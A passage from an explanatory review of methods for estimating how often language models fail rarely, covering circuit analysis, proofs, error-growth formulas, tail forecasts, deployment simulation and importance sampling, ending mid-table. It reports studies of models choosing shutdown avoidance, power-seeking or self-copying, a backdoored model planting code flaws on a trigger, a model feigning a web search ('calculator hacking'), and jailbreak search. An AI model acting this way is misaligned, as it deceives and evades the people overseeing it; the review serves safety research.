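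The greater-than circuit did not fail the test, since its top answer matched the full model's even on its ten worst pairs. The researchers could also have predicted that these pairs would be difficult, because the range started late in the century, leaving few valid answers, while the replacement allowed almost any.

By the researchers' formula, random search with about 31,000 independent samples can put a reliable upper bound on the 99.9th percentile of the divergence. That bound doesn't limit how badly the circuit can do on the remaining one input in 1,000. The IOI data also contained only eight different objects, so the test couldn't reveal a component that responds to a ninth.

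Later work suggests that the missing part of a circuit may be large. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) measured how many connections a circuit needs to reach a given faithfulness on the IOI task. In a model with standard training, faithfulness rose much more slowly after 85–90%, so closing the rest of the gap took a much larger circuit. In a model trained to withstand adversarial inputs, faithfulness kept rising steeply over the same range. If the cause of a rare error lies in that last 10%, researchers studying a standard model may have to search far more connections than the compact circuit contains.

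### From explanation to proof

A proof would cover rare failures as well as average performance. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to turn an explanation of a network into a guarantee about its accuracy. They trained 151 one-layer Transformers to give the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. There are only 64⁴, or about 17 million, possible inputs, so the researchers could run all of them. The models' average accuracy was 99.92%.

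The attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number one below it, then copies whatever it attends to. The copying is reliable for numbers above about 6. All four numbers are 6 or lower in (7/64)⁴ of the inputs, or about 1 in 7,000. Since the average error rate was about 1 in 1,250, most errors must occur on other inputs. Near-ties are a plausible source. For the input 40, 39, 39, 39, a ratio of 3.4 leaves the largest number with only about 53% of the attention, because the three 39s share the rest.

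The researchers then used the explanation to prove lower bounds on accuracy without running every input. The more they relied on it, the shorter the calculation became and the less it guaranteed:

| Method | Guaranteed accuracy | Approximate number of operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.92% | 140 trillion |
| Use part of the explanation | 95.31% | 34 million |
| Use the full explanation | 70.2% | 2 million |

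The guarantee weakens because the explanation leaves out many small numbers in the network that look like noise. They mostly do no harm in practice, but a proof has to assume that they combine in the worst possible way unless someone can show otherwise, and these worst cases multiply from one step to the next. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why the noise stays harmless. They suggest replacing guarantees with estimates of typical behaviour, which would be tighter but not certain.

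Even the 95.31% bound allows an error rate of one in 21, about 60 times the true rate. With a bound this loose, we couldn't distinguish a network that fails once in a million uses from one that fails once in a hundred. We also can't test every input on longer tasks, because there are more than 10¹⁷⁷ flip-flop strings of 512 symbols.

### Errors that happen every time

Diagnosis should be easier when an error can be reproduced reliably. Some language models say that 9.11 is bigger than 9.8. *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (Sandoval, 2025) reports that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct made this mistake in all 1,000 runs when the question had a question-and-answer layout, and in none of 1,000 runs with a plainer layout. With one layout that works and one that fails, a researcher can use activation patching, which means copying activations from the successful run into the failed one to see which of them change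 the answer.

The two runs visibly diverged at layer 25 of 32, but patching whole layers around that point produced gibberish. Patching only the output of the attention heads in layer 10 corrected the answer every time, and the reverse patch always caused the error. Sandoval concludes that the even-numbered heads handle the comparison, that patching any eight of the 16 even heads is enough to correct the answer, and that the odd-numbered heads can't help.

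The evidence for this is weak. Sandoval ran the model at temperature zero, so 1,000 runs of the same prompt amount to little more than one observation. Of five pairs of numbers, only two showed the error, and the patch repaired only one of those. Sandoval nevertheless claims success on 80% of the pairs.

The paper also describes its method inconsistently. The introduction says that the repair needs all 32 heads, while later sections say that eight are enough. A chart shows single even heads succeeding, but a table lists a success rate of zero for single heads. The main text describes the question-and-answer layout as the one that fails, but an appendix describes it as the one that works. The paper also describes testing every combination of even heads and every combination of odd heads 50 times each, which would take about 6.5 million runs, but it mentions only a little over 3,000.

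The proposed rule about even and odd heads is also implausible, because a head's number is just a label. A programmer could swap neighbouring heads together with their weights without changing any of the model's answers. Patching layer 10 may really affect the answer to this one question, but that rule needs independent replication before anyone relies on it.

The approach is sound and could work on copy errors. With greedy sampling, a flip-flop error is repeatable once found. A researcher could change the ignored bits in a failing string until the answer became right, then patch activations between the two strings to find the heads responsible. Liu and colleagues relied mainly on attention patterns and did not run this test. A successful patch would explain one error in one network. The researcher would have to repeat the test on a large sample of failing strings to find out how many other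 errors have the same cause, and then on retrained networks, which fail on different strings.

Comparing a good run with a bad one is less informative when the failure is a rare draw. If a model gives a harmful answer to a prompt once in a million samples, its activations are the same in both runs until the first token that differs, and that token differs only because of random sampling. Patching can't explain why the bad token was sampled, though it may help explain why its probability was one in a million rather than one in a billion.

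## Can small tests predict rarer failures at larger scale?

A developer could forecast a language model's rare failures without fully explaining them if some measurable quantity changed smoothly between a small test and the conditions in which the failures occur. Hydrologists similarly estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of river levels, because the highest levels tend to follow a regular pattern.

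Researchers have tried to predict rare failures from small tests by using task length and the number of queries. Models make more mistakes on longer tasks, so the errors on long tasks may predict the much rarer errors on short ones. The more prompts people send, the riskier the worst of them is likely to be, so the riskiest prompts in a small test may predict the riskiest among millions.

### Errors that build up with length

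*A Model of Errors in Transformers* (Raju and Netrapalli, 2026) studies repetitive tasks with one right answer, such as reversing a list of digits or adding two long numbers. As in the flip-flop task, the model needs only a few earlier tokens at each step and should ignore the rest.

If a model had the same small, independent chance of a mistake at every step, its accuracy would fall steadily with task length. Such a model, if it failed on 37% of tasks of length 100, would fail on about 11% of tasks of length 25. Raju and Netrapalli found that a formula of this kind fitted their data badly, because accuracy stayed close to 100% on short tasks and then fell quickly as tasks got longer.

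To explain this, they assume that on a given task the language model behaves like a small Transformer whose weights differ slightly from those of a perfect one. These differences send some attention to irrelevant tokens and move the final activations away from their correct values. The model gets the task wrong if the largest error in these activations across its answer exceeds a threshold τ.

They also assume that this largest error has q independent components, each normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σc, where c is the length of the task. Here q is roughly the number of wrong tokens that could plausibly compete with the right one. The error grows in proportion to length because the same faulty weights act on every token, so the small errors add up instead of cancelling out.

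The answer is right if the squares of the q components add up to less than τ². Under these assumptions, the accuracy is

a = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2),

where r = qσ²/τ² measures the noise per token relative to the threshold. The function γ(s, y) is the integral of tˢ⁻¹e⁻ᵗ from 0 to y, and Γ(s) is the same integral from 0 to infinity. The researchers fit only r and q to the data.

When q is 2, the error rate simplifies to

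1 − a = exp(−1/(rc²)).

With r = 0.0001, the model fails on about 1 in 9 million tasks of length 25, 1.8% of tasks of length 50 and 37% of tasks of length 100. A developer who tested only at length 25 would almost certainly see no errors, and so would have no evidence that the model often fails at length 100.

At very long lengths, accuracy declines more gently. When y is close to zero, e⁻ᵗ is close to 1 throughout the integral, so γ(s, y) is about yˢ/s. Accuracy is then proportional to 1/c² raised to the power q/2, which is c to the power −q. With q = 2, doubling the length of a very long task divides the accuracy by four. (The main text of the paper gives an exponent twice as large, but the expansion in its appendix agrees with this one.)

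### How well the formula fits

Raju and Netrapalli tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 on eight tasks, using about 200,000 prompts. The tasks were list reversal, ordinary addition, addition by a prescribed algorithm, binary addition, multiplication, a chain of linear calculations, the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, and a search for the non-adjacent numbers in a list with the largest sum. The formula fitted well in almost every case. For list reversal, the fitted values imply that Flash gets half its answers right at a length of about 65 and Pro at about 170.

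Several of the prompts spelled out the algorithm, so the models didn't have to work out a method. Their accuracy still collapsed as the tasks got longer. Earlier researchers had attributed such a collapse on the Tower of Hanoi to a failure of reasoning, but Raju and Netrapalli argue that accumulated noise explains it better.

The formula failed completely for Gemini Pro on ordinary addition, where the model's errors were erratic. The researchers suspect that Pro uses different methods for numbers of different lengths, in which case no single pair of values for r and q could fit its accuracy. When they made Pro follow a prescribed algorithm, its accuracy fitted the formula. A developer who extrapolates from one length to another is therefore assuming that the model uses the same method for both.

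A good fit doesn't show that attention causes the errors. Raju and Netrapalli looked only at the models' answers, and any other error that accumulates and then crosses a threshold could produce a similar curve. The data also don't show how the errors accumulate. A version of the formula in which the error grows with the square root of length, as it would if the errors were unrelated, fitted equally well on average. The researchers preferred proportional growth because its values of q were easier to interpret as a number of competing tokens. Even so, q was 0.56 for Pro on addition with the prescribed algorithm, which can't be a literal count of tokens.

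One experiment supports the idea that attention plays a role. The researchers told Flash to label each digit with a power of x before multiplying, which should make the right digit easier to find. With this prompt, Flash did better than Pro did with the ordinary prompt. But the new prompt also changed the steps of the calculation, so the labels may not be the only reason Flash did better.

### The short tasks where errors are rare

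The study provides little evidence about rare failures, which are on the part of the curve where tasks are short and nearly all answers are right. Raju and Netrapalli usually ran about 200 prompts for each model at each length, and by the rule of three, even 200 right answers out of 200 are compatible with an error rate of 1.5%. They also left out the 1.3% of answers that their software could not read. The omission hardly matters when the error rate is 37%, but at a length where the formula gives one error in 1,000, the missing answers could contain more failures than the rest.

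The formula overestimated Flash's accuracy on list reversal at the small lengths where the researchers could compare it with the data. Overestimating accuracy is dangerous because a developer relying on the formula would expect fewer failures than actually occur.

The figure of 1 in 9 million also depends heavily on the normal distribution, which Raju and Netrapalli say they chose for simplicity. In the example with q = 2, a failure at length 50 requires noise twice as large, relative to its usual size, as a failure at length 100, and a failure at length 25 requires noise four times as large. Tests at lengths of 50 and above therefore show how often moderately large noise occurs, and the formula uses the normal distribution to estimate how often larger noise occurs.

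Suppose instead that very large noise is more common than the normal distribution allows. At length 50, the error rate in the example is changing as the eighth power of length. If it kept changing at that rate on shorter tasks, halving the length would divide the error rate by 2⁸, or 256. The two versions would then agree exactly at every length from 50 upwards:

| Task length | Error rate with normal noise | Error rate with the heavier tail |
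|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 37% |
| 50 | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 40 | 0.19% | 0.31% |
| 25 | 1 in 9 million | 1 in 14,000 |

With 200 prompts at length 40, a researcher would expect 0.4 errors from one version and 0.6 from the other, a difference far too small to detect. At length 25, the rates differ by a factor of more than 600, and about 42,000 prompts without an error would rule out the heavier tail. Tests of that size are practical, since the flip-flop tests included hundreds of thousands of reads. Confirming the rate of 1 in 9 million would take tens of millions of prompts.

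### From risky prompts to riskier ones

Most harmful behaviour has no equivalent of task length, so developers extrapolate over the number of queries instead. If a test has produced failures, they can multiply its failure rate by the number of queries to estimate how many failures will occur in use. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses this method. Its comparison between models depends on what counts as a failure, for example whether gibberish does. If the test produced no failures, the estimate is zero, however many queries the model will receive.

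Jones and colleagues get more information from each prompt by using its elicitation probability, p, the chance that one sampled answer shows the behaviour. If p is 1% for one prompt and one in a billion for another, the model will probably answer both well in the test. A count of failures would then treat the two prompts alike, although the model was much more likely to fail on the first.

The researchers convert each elicitation probability into an elicitation score,

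ψ = −ln(−ln p).

The score rises with p and has no upper or lower limit, so a straight line drawn through the scores can never give a probability above 1.

Let S(ψ) be the share of prompts that score above ψ. Jones and colleagues assume that for the highest scores, the logarithm of this share falls in a straight line:

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b,

where a is negative. Now let Q(n) be the score that one prompt in n exceeds. By definition S(Q(n)) = 1/n, so

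ln(1/n) = a × Q(n) + b,

and therefore

Q(n) = −(ln n + b)/a.

Every tenfold increase in n adds the same amount to the score. To make a forecast, the researchers fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test, extend the line to a larger n, and convert the result back into a probability.

Suppose one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability above 1%, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 5%. The score rises by 0.43 between these two points, and it rises by 0.43 again for each further factor of ten:

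| Number of prompts, n | Probability that one prompt in n exceeds | −ln p | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 4.61 | −1.53 |
| 1,000 | 5% | 3.00 | −1.10 |
| 10,000 | 14% | 1.95 | −0.67 |
| 100,000 | 28% | 1.27 | −0.24 |

The last two rows are forecasts. If the developer had measured 3% at 1,000 prompts instead of 5%, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would be 13%. If the developer had measured 8%, it would be 47%. The measurement at 1,000 prompts depends largely on the single riskiest prompt, so the forecast can change a lot from one test set to another.

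The same line shows how common highly dangerous prompts are. In the example, a probability of 50% has a score of 0.37, which the line reaches at about 2.5 million prompts. About one prompt in 2.5 million would therefore produce the behaviour at least half the time.

The chance of at least one failure rises much sooner. Among 100,000 prompts, about 1,000 would have an elicitation probability of at least 1%, and the chance that the model answers all 1,000 well is below 1 in 20,000. The developer can be almost certain of at least one failure, even though the model will probably answer the worst prompt well if someone tries it once.

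### Why the line might be straight

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics behind flood forecasts, gives a reason to expect a straight line. Under fairly general conditions, the highest value in a large sample follows one of three types of distribution, whatever the distribution of the individual values. One of the three is the Gumbel distribution, in which the chance of exceeding x is

1 − exp(−e^(−(x − μ)/β)),

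where μ sets its location and β its spread. When x is large, this is very close to e^(−(x − μ)/β), and its logarithm is a straight line with slope −1/β.

Jones and colleagues assume that elicitation scores are of the Gumbel type, which the theory doesn't guarantee. They argue for this by analogy with training, where the logarithm of a model's average error tends to fall linearly with the logarithm of computing power, and they treat drawing more prompts as a similar kind of search. The analogy makes the assumption reasonable, but only tests can show whether it holds.

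Even a distribution of the Gumbel type may not give a straight line over the range that matters. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* points out that the normal distribution belongs to this type, yet the logarithm of its tail curves downwards. A line fitted to a short stretch that looks straight will drift away from the curve when extended by several orders of magnitude.

### How accurate the forecasts were

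Jones and colleagues first tested their method on requests for dangerous information. For each of 19 requests, a model wrote 100,000 differently worded prompts. The researchers measured how likely each prompt was to produce one particular harmful sentence, because they could compute that probability exactly without sampling answers. They used sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

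For comparison, they also fitted a normal distribution to all the scores in the test set, a method they call log-normal. This uses the typical prompts as well as the riskiest ones. The table gives the average error of each method in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means that the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten. It includes their later test of misaligned actions, such as seeking power:

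| Forecast | Gumbel line | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous information: highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Dangerous information: share of prompts above a set probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Dangerous information: chance of at least one failure | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned actions: highest elicitation probability | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned actions: share of prompts above 50% | 1.05 | 4.1 |

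The Gumbel line did better on every measure, but an average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is still a factor of about 50. The forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. If that figure and the average cover the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. So the method was usually informative but occasionally very wrong, and a developer would not know in advance which forecasts were wrong.

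The Gumbel line's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal method. Overestimates are safer than underestimates, but too many overestimates may lead a developer to stop taking the forecasts seriously. Increasing the test set from 100 to 1,000 prompts reduced the Gumbel line's average error by 0.68 orders of magnitude and the log-normal method's by only 0.08, probably because a larger set contains more prompts from the extreme tail.

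Counting only a particular sentence as a failure is narrow, since a model can give the same dangerous information in many other words. The researchers therefore ran a smaller test in which they sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether an essential keyword appeared anywhere. The average error fell to 0.17 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.47 for assuming that the highest probability in use would equal the highest in the test. But the researchers extrapolated to 10,000 prompts at most, and the probabilities were much higher than those of particular sentences, which leaves less room for errors of many orders of magnitude.

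### Forecasting power-seeking choices

The test of misaligned actions covered cases where nobody was trying to misuse the model. Developers often adapt a language model to a job with a system prompt, a set of instructions that precedes the user's message. A seemingly harmless instruction might make the model more inclined to seek power. Jones and colleagues generated about 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as medicine, sales and education, with different tones and levels of detail.

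They combined these with multiple-choice questions and measured the probability that Claude 3.5 Sonnet would pick the misaligned answer. In one question, a government agency asks for help, and the model can either analyse data for the agency's existing policies or design new ones. The researchers counted the second choice as power-seeking. They had 41 questions about power, 33 about avoiding shutdown and 33 about copying the model or its data to somewhere outside the developer's control.

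The forecasts of the highest probability were off by only 0.06 orders of magnitude, or about 15%. Much of this accuracy probably comes from easy cases, where some system prompt in the test already makes the model choose the misaligned answer almost every time, so the highest probability can't rise much further. On questions where no prompt in the test reached 50%, the average error was 0.19 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.28 for the log-normal method. These are the questions where a developer needs a forecast, because the model preferred the aligned answer under every prompt in the test.

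The researchers also forecast how many system prompts would push the probability above 50%, again using only test sets in which none did. The Gumbel line was off by a factor of about 11 on average, and the log-normal method by a factor of more than 10,000. A forecast that one system prompt in 10,000 will cause trouble is still a useful warning if the true figure is one in 1,000, but the log-normal forecast could make it look as if the problem would never arise.

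When the researchers combined the probabilities from ten questions at a time, the advantage of fitting the tail separately nearly disappeared, so it may matter less for predicting a broad tendency than for predicting a single choice. The questions were also synthetic, and the researchers caution that a model's multiple-choice answers may not match what it does in open-ended work. For example, a model that prefers to design new policies in a quiz might not try to seize control in practice.

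None of these tests extrapolated by more than three orders of magnitude. Jones and colleagues had to measure the true answer to check each forecast, so they kept the larger sets small enough to test. Going from 1,000 prompts to a billion would extend the line by six orders of magnitude, twice as far as any forecast they checked.

### When the test lacks the worst kind of prompt

In all these experiments, the test prompts and the later prompts came from the same source. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* tries the method on real prompts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. The researchers took prompts that WildChat marks as toxic and computed the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. For all eleven models, from 270 million to 32 billion parameters, the method's forecast of the highest probability was too low.

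A forecast can fail badly even when it doesn't extrapolate far beyond the data. In one case, 250 prompts were used to forecast the risk of the riskiest prompt among another 2,050. The forecast was too low by a factor of about 60, although it extrapolated by less than a factor of ten. This case was chosen to illustrate a large error, and it was the ninth worst underestimate among 40 sets of prompts.

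The researchers separate the error into three parts. Random noise affects every forecast, because the ten highest scores differ from one test set to the next. With the standard way of placing those scores on the graph, noise alone makes the forecast too high on average, so it can't easily explain why all eleven forecasts were too low. (The eleven results aren't independent, since the models answered the same kind of prompts.)

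The forecast will be too low if the risk of the worst prompts rises faster than the fitted line, and too high if it rises more slowly. Fitting a more flexible curve can reduce this error.

The remaining part of the error comes from a rare kind of prompt that the test set happens to lack. If this kind makes up a share ε of all prompts, the chance that a test of m prompts misses it while n prompts in use include it is

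(1 − ε)ᵐ × [1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ].

If a kind of prompt makes up one in 10,000 prompts, there is about a 90% chance that it will be absent from a test of 1,000 prompts but appear in a deployment of 100,000. When that happens, no curve fitted to the test scores can correct the resulting error, because all those scores come from other kinds of prompt.

This can happen even when the test and the later prompts come from the same source. If the sources differ, checking that they look alike gives little protection. The paper proves that two distributions can be arbitrarily close by two standard measures and still have very different extremes. Suppose two in every billion prompts are now of a new kind, on which the model nearly always fails. Almost any average over the prompts will barely change, but there is an 86% chance that a billion prompts will include at least one of the new kind.

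The researchers propose retraining the model to make its failures easier to forecast, rather than improving the forecasting method. They repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small test set and a larger set representing deployment, then adjusted the model to reduce the forecasting error. In one experiment, a model had to keep a password secret from users who tried to extract it. Retraining reduced the squared error of the forecast by a factor of about 60 and made the worst leaks far less likely.

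A gentler version of the training cut the squared error on the toxic WildChat prompts to about a third. This approach may help developers who have to make many forecasts from small tests. But the training needs examples of the rare, risky prompts, so it can't prepare a model for a kind of prompt nobody has thought of.

### Failures with no near misses

The forecasts also work only if some test prompts bring the model closer to failing than others, and the pattern among them continues to the prompts that do make it fail. This is plausible for persuasion, because slightly better arguments may make a harmful answer slightly more likely.

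Extrapolating from a small test fails when a behaviour depends on one exact trigger. Suppose someone trains a model to put a security flaw into its code whenever the prompt contains a certain 20-character string, and the model behaves on every other prompt exactly as it would have without this training. If no test prompt contains the string, the test scores and the line fitted through the ten highest will be the same whether or not the trigger exists.

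Near misses can be difficult to measure even when they exist. Jones and colleagues could calculate exact probabilities for a fixed sentence or a multiple-choice answer, but for open-ended harm they had to sample many answers to each prompt. If none of the 100 samples for a prompt is harmful, the estimated probability is zero, and its score is minus infinity, which cannot be plotted. The method needs usable scores for about ten prompts, so a developer who relies on sampling must already have seen several failures. In some cases, the researchers had to raise the number of samples per prompt from 100 to 500 to get enough usable scores.

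Better estimates of small probabilities would reduce this problem. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes using its estimates as inputs to the forecast. Angell and colleagues have already combined their estimates with extreme value theory. They used 30% of a set of 7,725 prompts to predict the worst risk among the other 70%, so they extrapolated to only a little over twice as many prompts.

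### Forecasts checked against real use

The largest comparison with real use tests a simpler forecast, made without extrapolating. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI researchers replayed past conversations with new models and used the rate of each kind of misbehaviour as their forecast. They then measured the rates in real traffic after release. For GPT-5.4, they finalised their forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the results.

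Across three model releases, the forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the true rates. Forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but the rates ranged from about one to more than 100 per 100,000 replies, so even a rough forecast would put the common problems above the rare ones. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. But it came closer than the old rate on eight of the 11 rates that rose or fell by at least a factor of 1.5.

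The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for information. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the true rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Changes in users' prompts could not explain most of the error, because it remained when the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations. This pointed to differences between the simulated software and the real product. A forecast can therefore fail even with the right prompts if the test gives the model slightly different tools.

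Prompts also change. For a typical kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more during one model's life than from one model to the next, although updates to the system prompt may account for some of this. Outsiders' test prompts differ more from current use because outsiders have no access to recent traffic. Using old WildChat conversations instead of recent ones raised the average error from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44. This loss of accuracy is fairly small for a forecast that anyone with access to the model could make.

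All these behaviours were common enough to count. Even so, the forecasts were less reliable for the rarer ones. For example, the researchers predicted 1.3 extremist replies per 100,000 from GPT-5.4 and later found 4.6. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. To find such failures, the researchers suggest choosing conversations in which the model is more likely to fail, then correcting the estimated failure rate for that choice.

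## Can a tiny probability be estimated by searching for failures?

The OpenAI researchers suggest sampling where failures are more likely and then correcting for the bias this introduces, an old statistical technique called importance sampling. Because it uses a search for failures to estimate how often they happen, the estimate depends on how well the search works.

### Counting failures where they are common

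Let p(x) be the probability of an input or answer x in normal use, and let f(x) be 1 if x is a failure and 0 if it isn't. The probability of a failure is

μ = Σ p(x) f(x).

Now let q(x) be the probability of x under a different distribution, the proposal, which produces failures more often. Multiplying and dividing by q(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

μ = Σ q(x) × (p(x)/q(x)) × f(x).

The failure probability is the average of (p(x)/q(x)) × f(x) over samples from the proposal. A researcher can therefore estimate it by sampling from the proposal, giving each failure a weight of p(x)/q(x) and everything else a weight of zero, and averaging the weights. The estimate is right on average as long as the proposal can produce every failure that can occur in normal use.

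Suppose a failure has a probability of one in a million, and a proposal distribution makes it occur in 10% of samples, with a weight of 0.00001 each time. A run of 1,000 samples will contain about 100 failures, so the estimate will be about 100 × 0.00001 / 1,000, or one in a million. The number of failures typically varies by about 9.5 between runs, so the estimate is usually within about 10% of the truth. Direct sampling also needs about 100 failures to be that precise, which would take about 100 million samples.

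In the flip-flop task, only 1 in 38,000 ordinary strings has no write in the last 100 instructions before the final read. A researcher could generate only strings of this kind and give each error on the final read a weight of 1/38,000. If a model got 1% of these reads wrong, 10,000 strings would produce about 100 errors and an estimated error rate of 1 in 3.8 million on ordinary strings. Direct sampling would need about 380 million strings to find as many of these errors. But the estimate leaves out any errors on strings with a more recent write, which this method never generates.

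### Why the weights matter

A proposal can produce many failures and still be useless for estimating the failure probability, as with the sparse flip-flop strings. Each ignore instruction in a sparse string multiplies the string's weight by 0.8/0.98, and each write or read multiplies it by 10. A typical string's weight is about 10⁻¹⁷. The weights of all strings from a proposal must average 1, so almost all the weight must come from strings with far more writes and reads, which a sparse test set practically never contains.

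Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, show how the number of failures and the spread of their weights affect the estimate. If a share r of the proposal's samples are failures, the variance of an estimate from N samples is

(μ²/N) × [(1 − r)/r + D/r],

where D measures how unevenly the proposal raises the probabilities of different failures. D is zero if the proposal multiplies them all by the same factor. The worked example above assumed this, and the formula then gives the same typical error of 9.5%.

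Now suppose that half of the one-in-a-million probability comes from harmful prose and half from harmful computer code. The proposal writes harmful prose in 10% of samples but harmful code in only 1 in 100,000. In 99% of runs with 1,000 samples, no harmful code appears. The estimate is then about one in 2 million, half the true value, and every failure has the same weight, so the results show no sign of a problem. In the other 1% of runs, a piece of harmful code with a weight of 0.05 raises the estimate to about 50 times the true value. The estimate is still correct on average, but a researcher would need about 2.5 million samples for 10% precision, instead of about 1,000.

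This lopsided pattern is typical. Because weights are never negative, Markov's inequality implies that an estimate that is right on average can exceed k times the true value in at most 1/k of runs. But it can fall far below the true value in nearly all runs. A surprisingly low estimate is therefore less trustworthy than a surprisingly high one.

### A benchmark with known answers

To test how well a search works, researchers need rare events whose true probabilities they can measure. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) created a benchmark using Transformers with one, two and four layers, which were small enough to run billions of times. In each test, the rare event was the model producing a particular target token next. The models always chose the token with the highest logit, so all the randomness came from the input.

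The inputs came from eight distributions and were 21 to 34 tokens long. One distribution produced random hexadecimal characters, and others produced fragments of Python code, English words or Spanish text. Another produced "He screamed:" or "She screamed:" followed by a jumble of capital letters and punctuation. The researchers drew each token independently, so most inputs were nonsense, but the probability of any input was easy to calculate.

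For each model and distribution, Wu and Hilton ran 2³² random inputs, or about 4.3 billion, and counted how often the model output each token. They then chose up to 256 target tokens with probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. Even these "true" probabilities are imprecise for the rarest tokens, because a one-in-a-billion token appears only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs.

Each method could run the model about 2¹⁶ (65,536) times to estimate the probability of one target. In that many runs, direct sampling has a 48% chance of producing the most common targets at least once, and about a 1 in 15,000 chance of producing the rarest.

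### Two ways to search for inputs

Both of Wu and Hilton's search methods use gradients to estimate how much the target token's logit would change if a different token stood at a given position in the input. A gradient scores every possible replacement at once, so the researchers don't have to try them one by one.

Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling adjusts the probability of each token separately. It starts from the original distribution and repeats these steps:

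1. Draw a batch of 256 inputs from the current proposal and compute the gradients.
2. Average the gradients to get a score sᵢ(x) for each token x at each position i, and blend in the scores from earlier batches.
3. Make the new probability of each token proportional to pᵢ(x) × exp(sᵢ(x)/T), where T controls how strongly the scores count.

In every batch, the method also computes the weights of the inputs that produced the target. The final estimate is the average over all 256 batches. If the proposal makes each of five helpful tokens ten times as likely and leaves the rest roughly unchanged, an input with all five has a weight of about 0.00001.

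The method treats tokens independently, so it can't make a combination of tokens more likely without also making each of those tokens more likely. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model whose target logit is high only when the last two tokens are the same. The proposal distribution can make a particular token more likely in both positions, but it can't favour matching pairs in general.

Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling scores the whole input at once. Its proposal is

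q(x) ∝ p(x) × exp(M(x)/T),

where M(x) is the target token's logit on input x. This formula favours any input that brings the model close to producing the target, including inputs that do so through an unusual combination of tokens. Nobody can sample from it directly, because that would require the logit for every possible input. The method instead takes a random walk through the inputs:

1. Start with a random input and pick one position in it.
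2. Use the gradient at that position to choose a promising replacement token.
3. Run the model on the changed input, then accept or reject the change according to a rule that depends on how likely the proposal makes each version.
4. Repeat from the current input.

The rule sometimes accepts a change for the worse, which helps the walk escape dead ends. The rule also ensures that, in the long run, the walk visits each input in proportion to q(x). The researchers ran 32 walks in parallel, discarded the first 1,024 steps of each because they still depended on the starting point, and used the next 2,048 for the estimate.

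They based the walk's method for choosing replacement tokens on Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an algorithm for finding jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. They argue that any method of searching for bad inputs can be turned into a method of estimating their probability, as long as the weights can be calculated.

### Why the better method depends on the model

Wu and Hilton mainly scored the estimates by Itakura–Saito loss,

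μ/m − ln(μ/m) − 1,

where μ is the true probability and m is the estimate. The loss is zero for a perfect estimate, 6.7 for one that is ten times too low and 1.4 for one that is ten times too high. They also reported the squared error of the logarithms. Converted into a typical factor by which the estimates were wrong, it gives these results:

| Model | Best constant guess | Independent tokens | Random walk |
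|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 13 | 4.4 | 6.1 |
| Two layers | 14 | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| Four layers | 14 | 7.5 | 5.3 |

The constant guess, used here as a substitute for direct sampling, gives every target in a distribution the same probability. Both search methods do much better than this, but neither is precise. The independent-token method does best on the one-layer model, the random walk does best on the four-layer model, and the two perform nearly equally in between. The methods rank in the same order on the main loss.

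Wu and Hilton's explanation is that a larger model is less like a linear function and responds more to combinations of tokens. The independent-token method relies entirely on gradients, which are linear approximations. The random walk uses gradients only to suggest changes, then runs the model to measure the effect of each change.

One of the eight distributions fits this explanation especially well. Its prompts follow the pattern "A for American R for Return" and end with a random letter and "for". To predict the next word, a model must use the final letter and perhaps also what followed that letter earlier. As the models grew from one to four layers, the independent-token method's loss on these prompts rose from 0.80 to 2.30, close to the 2.50 of a constant guess, while the random walk's loss fell from 1.23 to 0.55. But the independent-token method still did better than the random walk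 on Spanish text with four layers, so model size isn't the only factor.

The figures in the table overstate how well both methods work. Before scoring the estimates, Wu and Hilton adjusted them with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, partly because many estimates were zero, where the loss is undefined. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* argues that a developer could not make this adjustment in practice, since the true probabilities are what the developer is trying to find.

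Wu and Hilton also acknowledge that single tokens are unrealistic targets, because a developer who feared one token could block it. Dangerous behaviour usually takes many tokens, and a model may produce it only occasionally in response to the same prompt.

### From rare inputs to rare answers

Importance sampling works for rare draws too. The prompt stays fixed, p(x) becomes the probability that the model gives answer x, and the proposal is another model that gives harmful answers more often. Angell and colleagues needed such a method because direct sampling was so expensive. Their 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful requests came to 3.13 million per model. The table gives the share of requests for which their judge flagged at least one answer as harmful:

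| Model | One greedy answer | 10,000 sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
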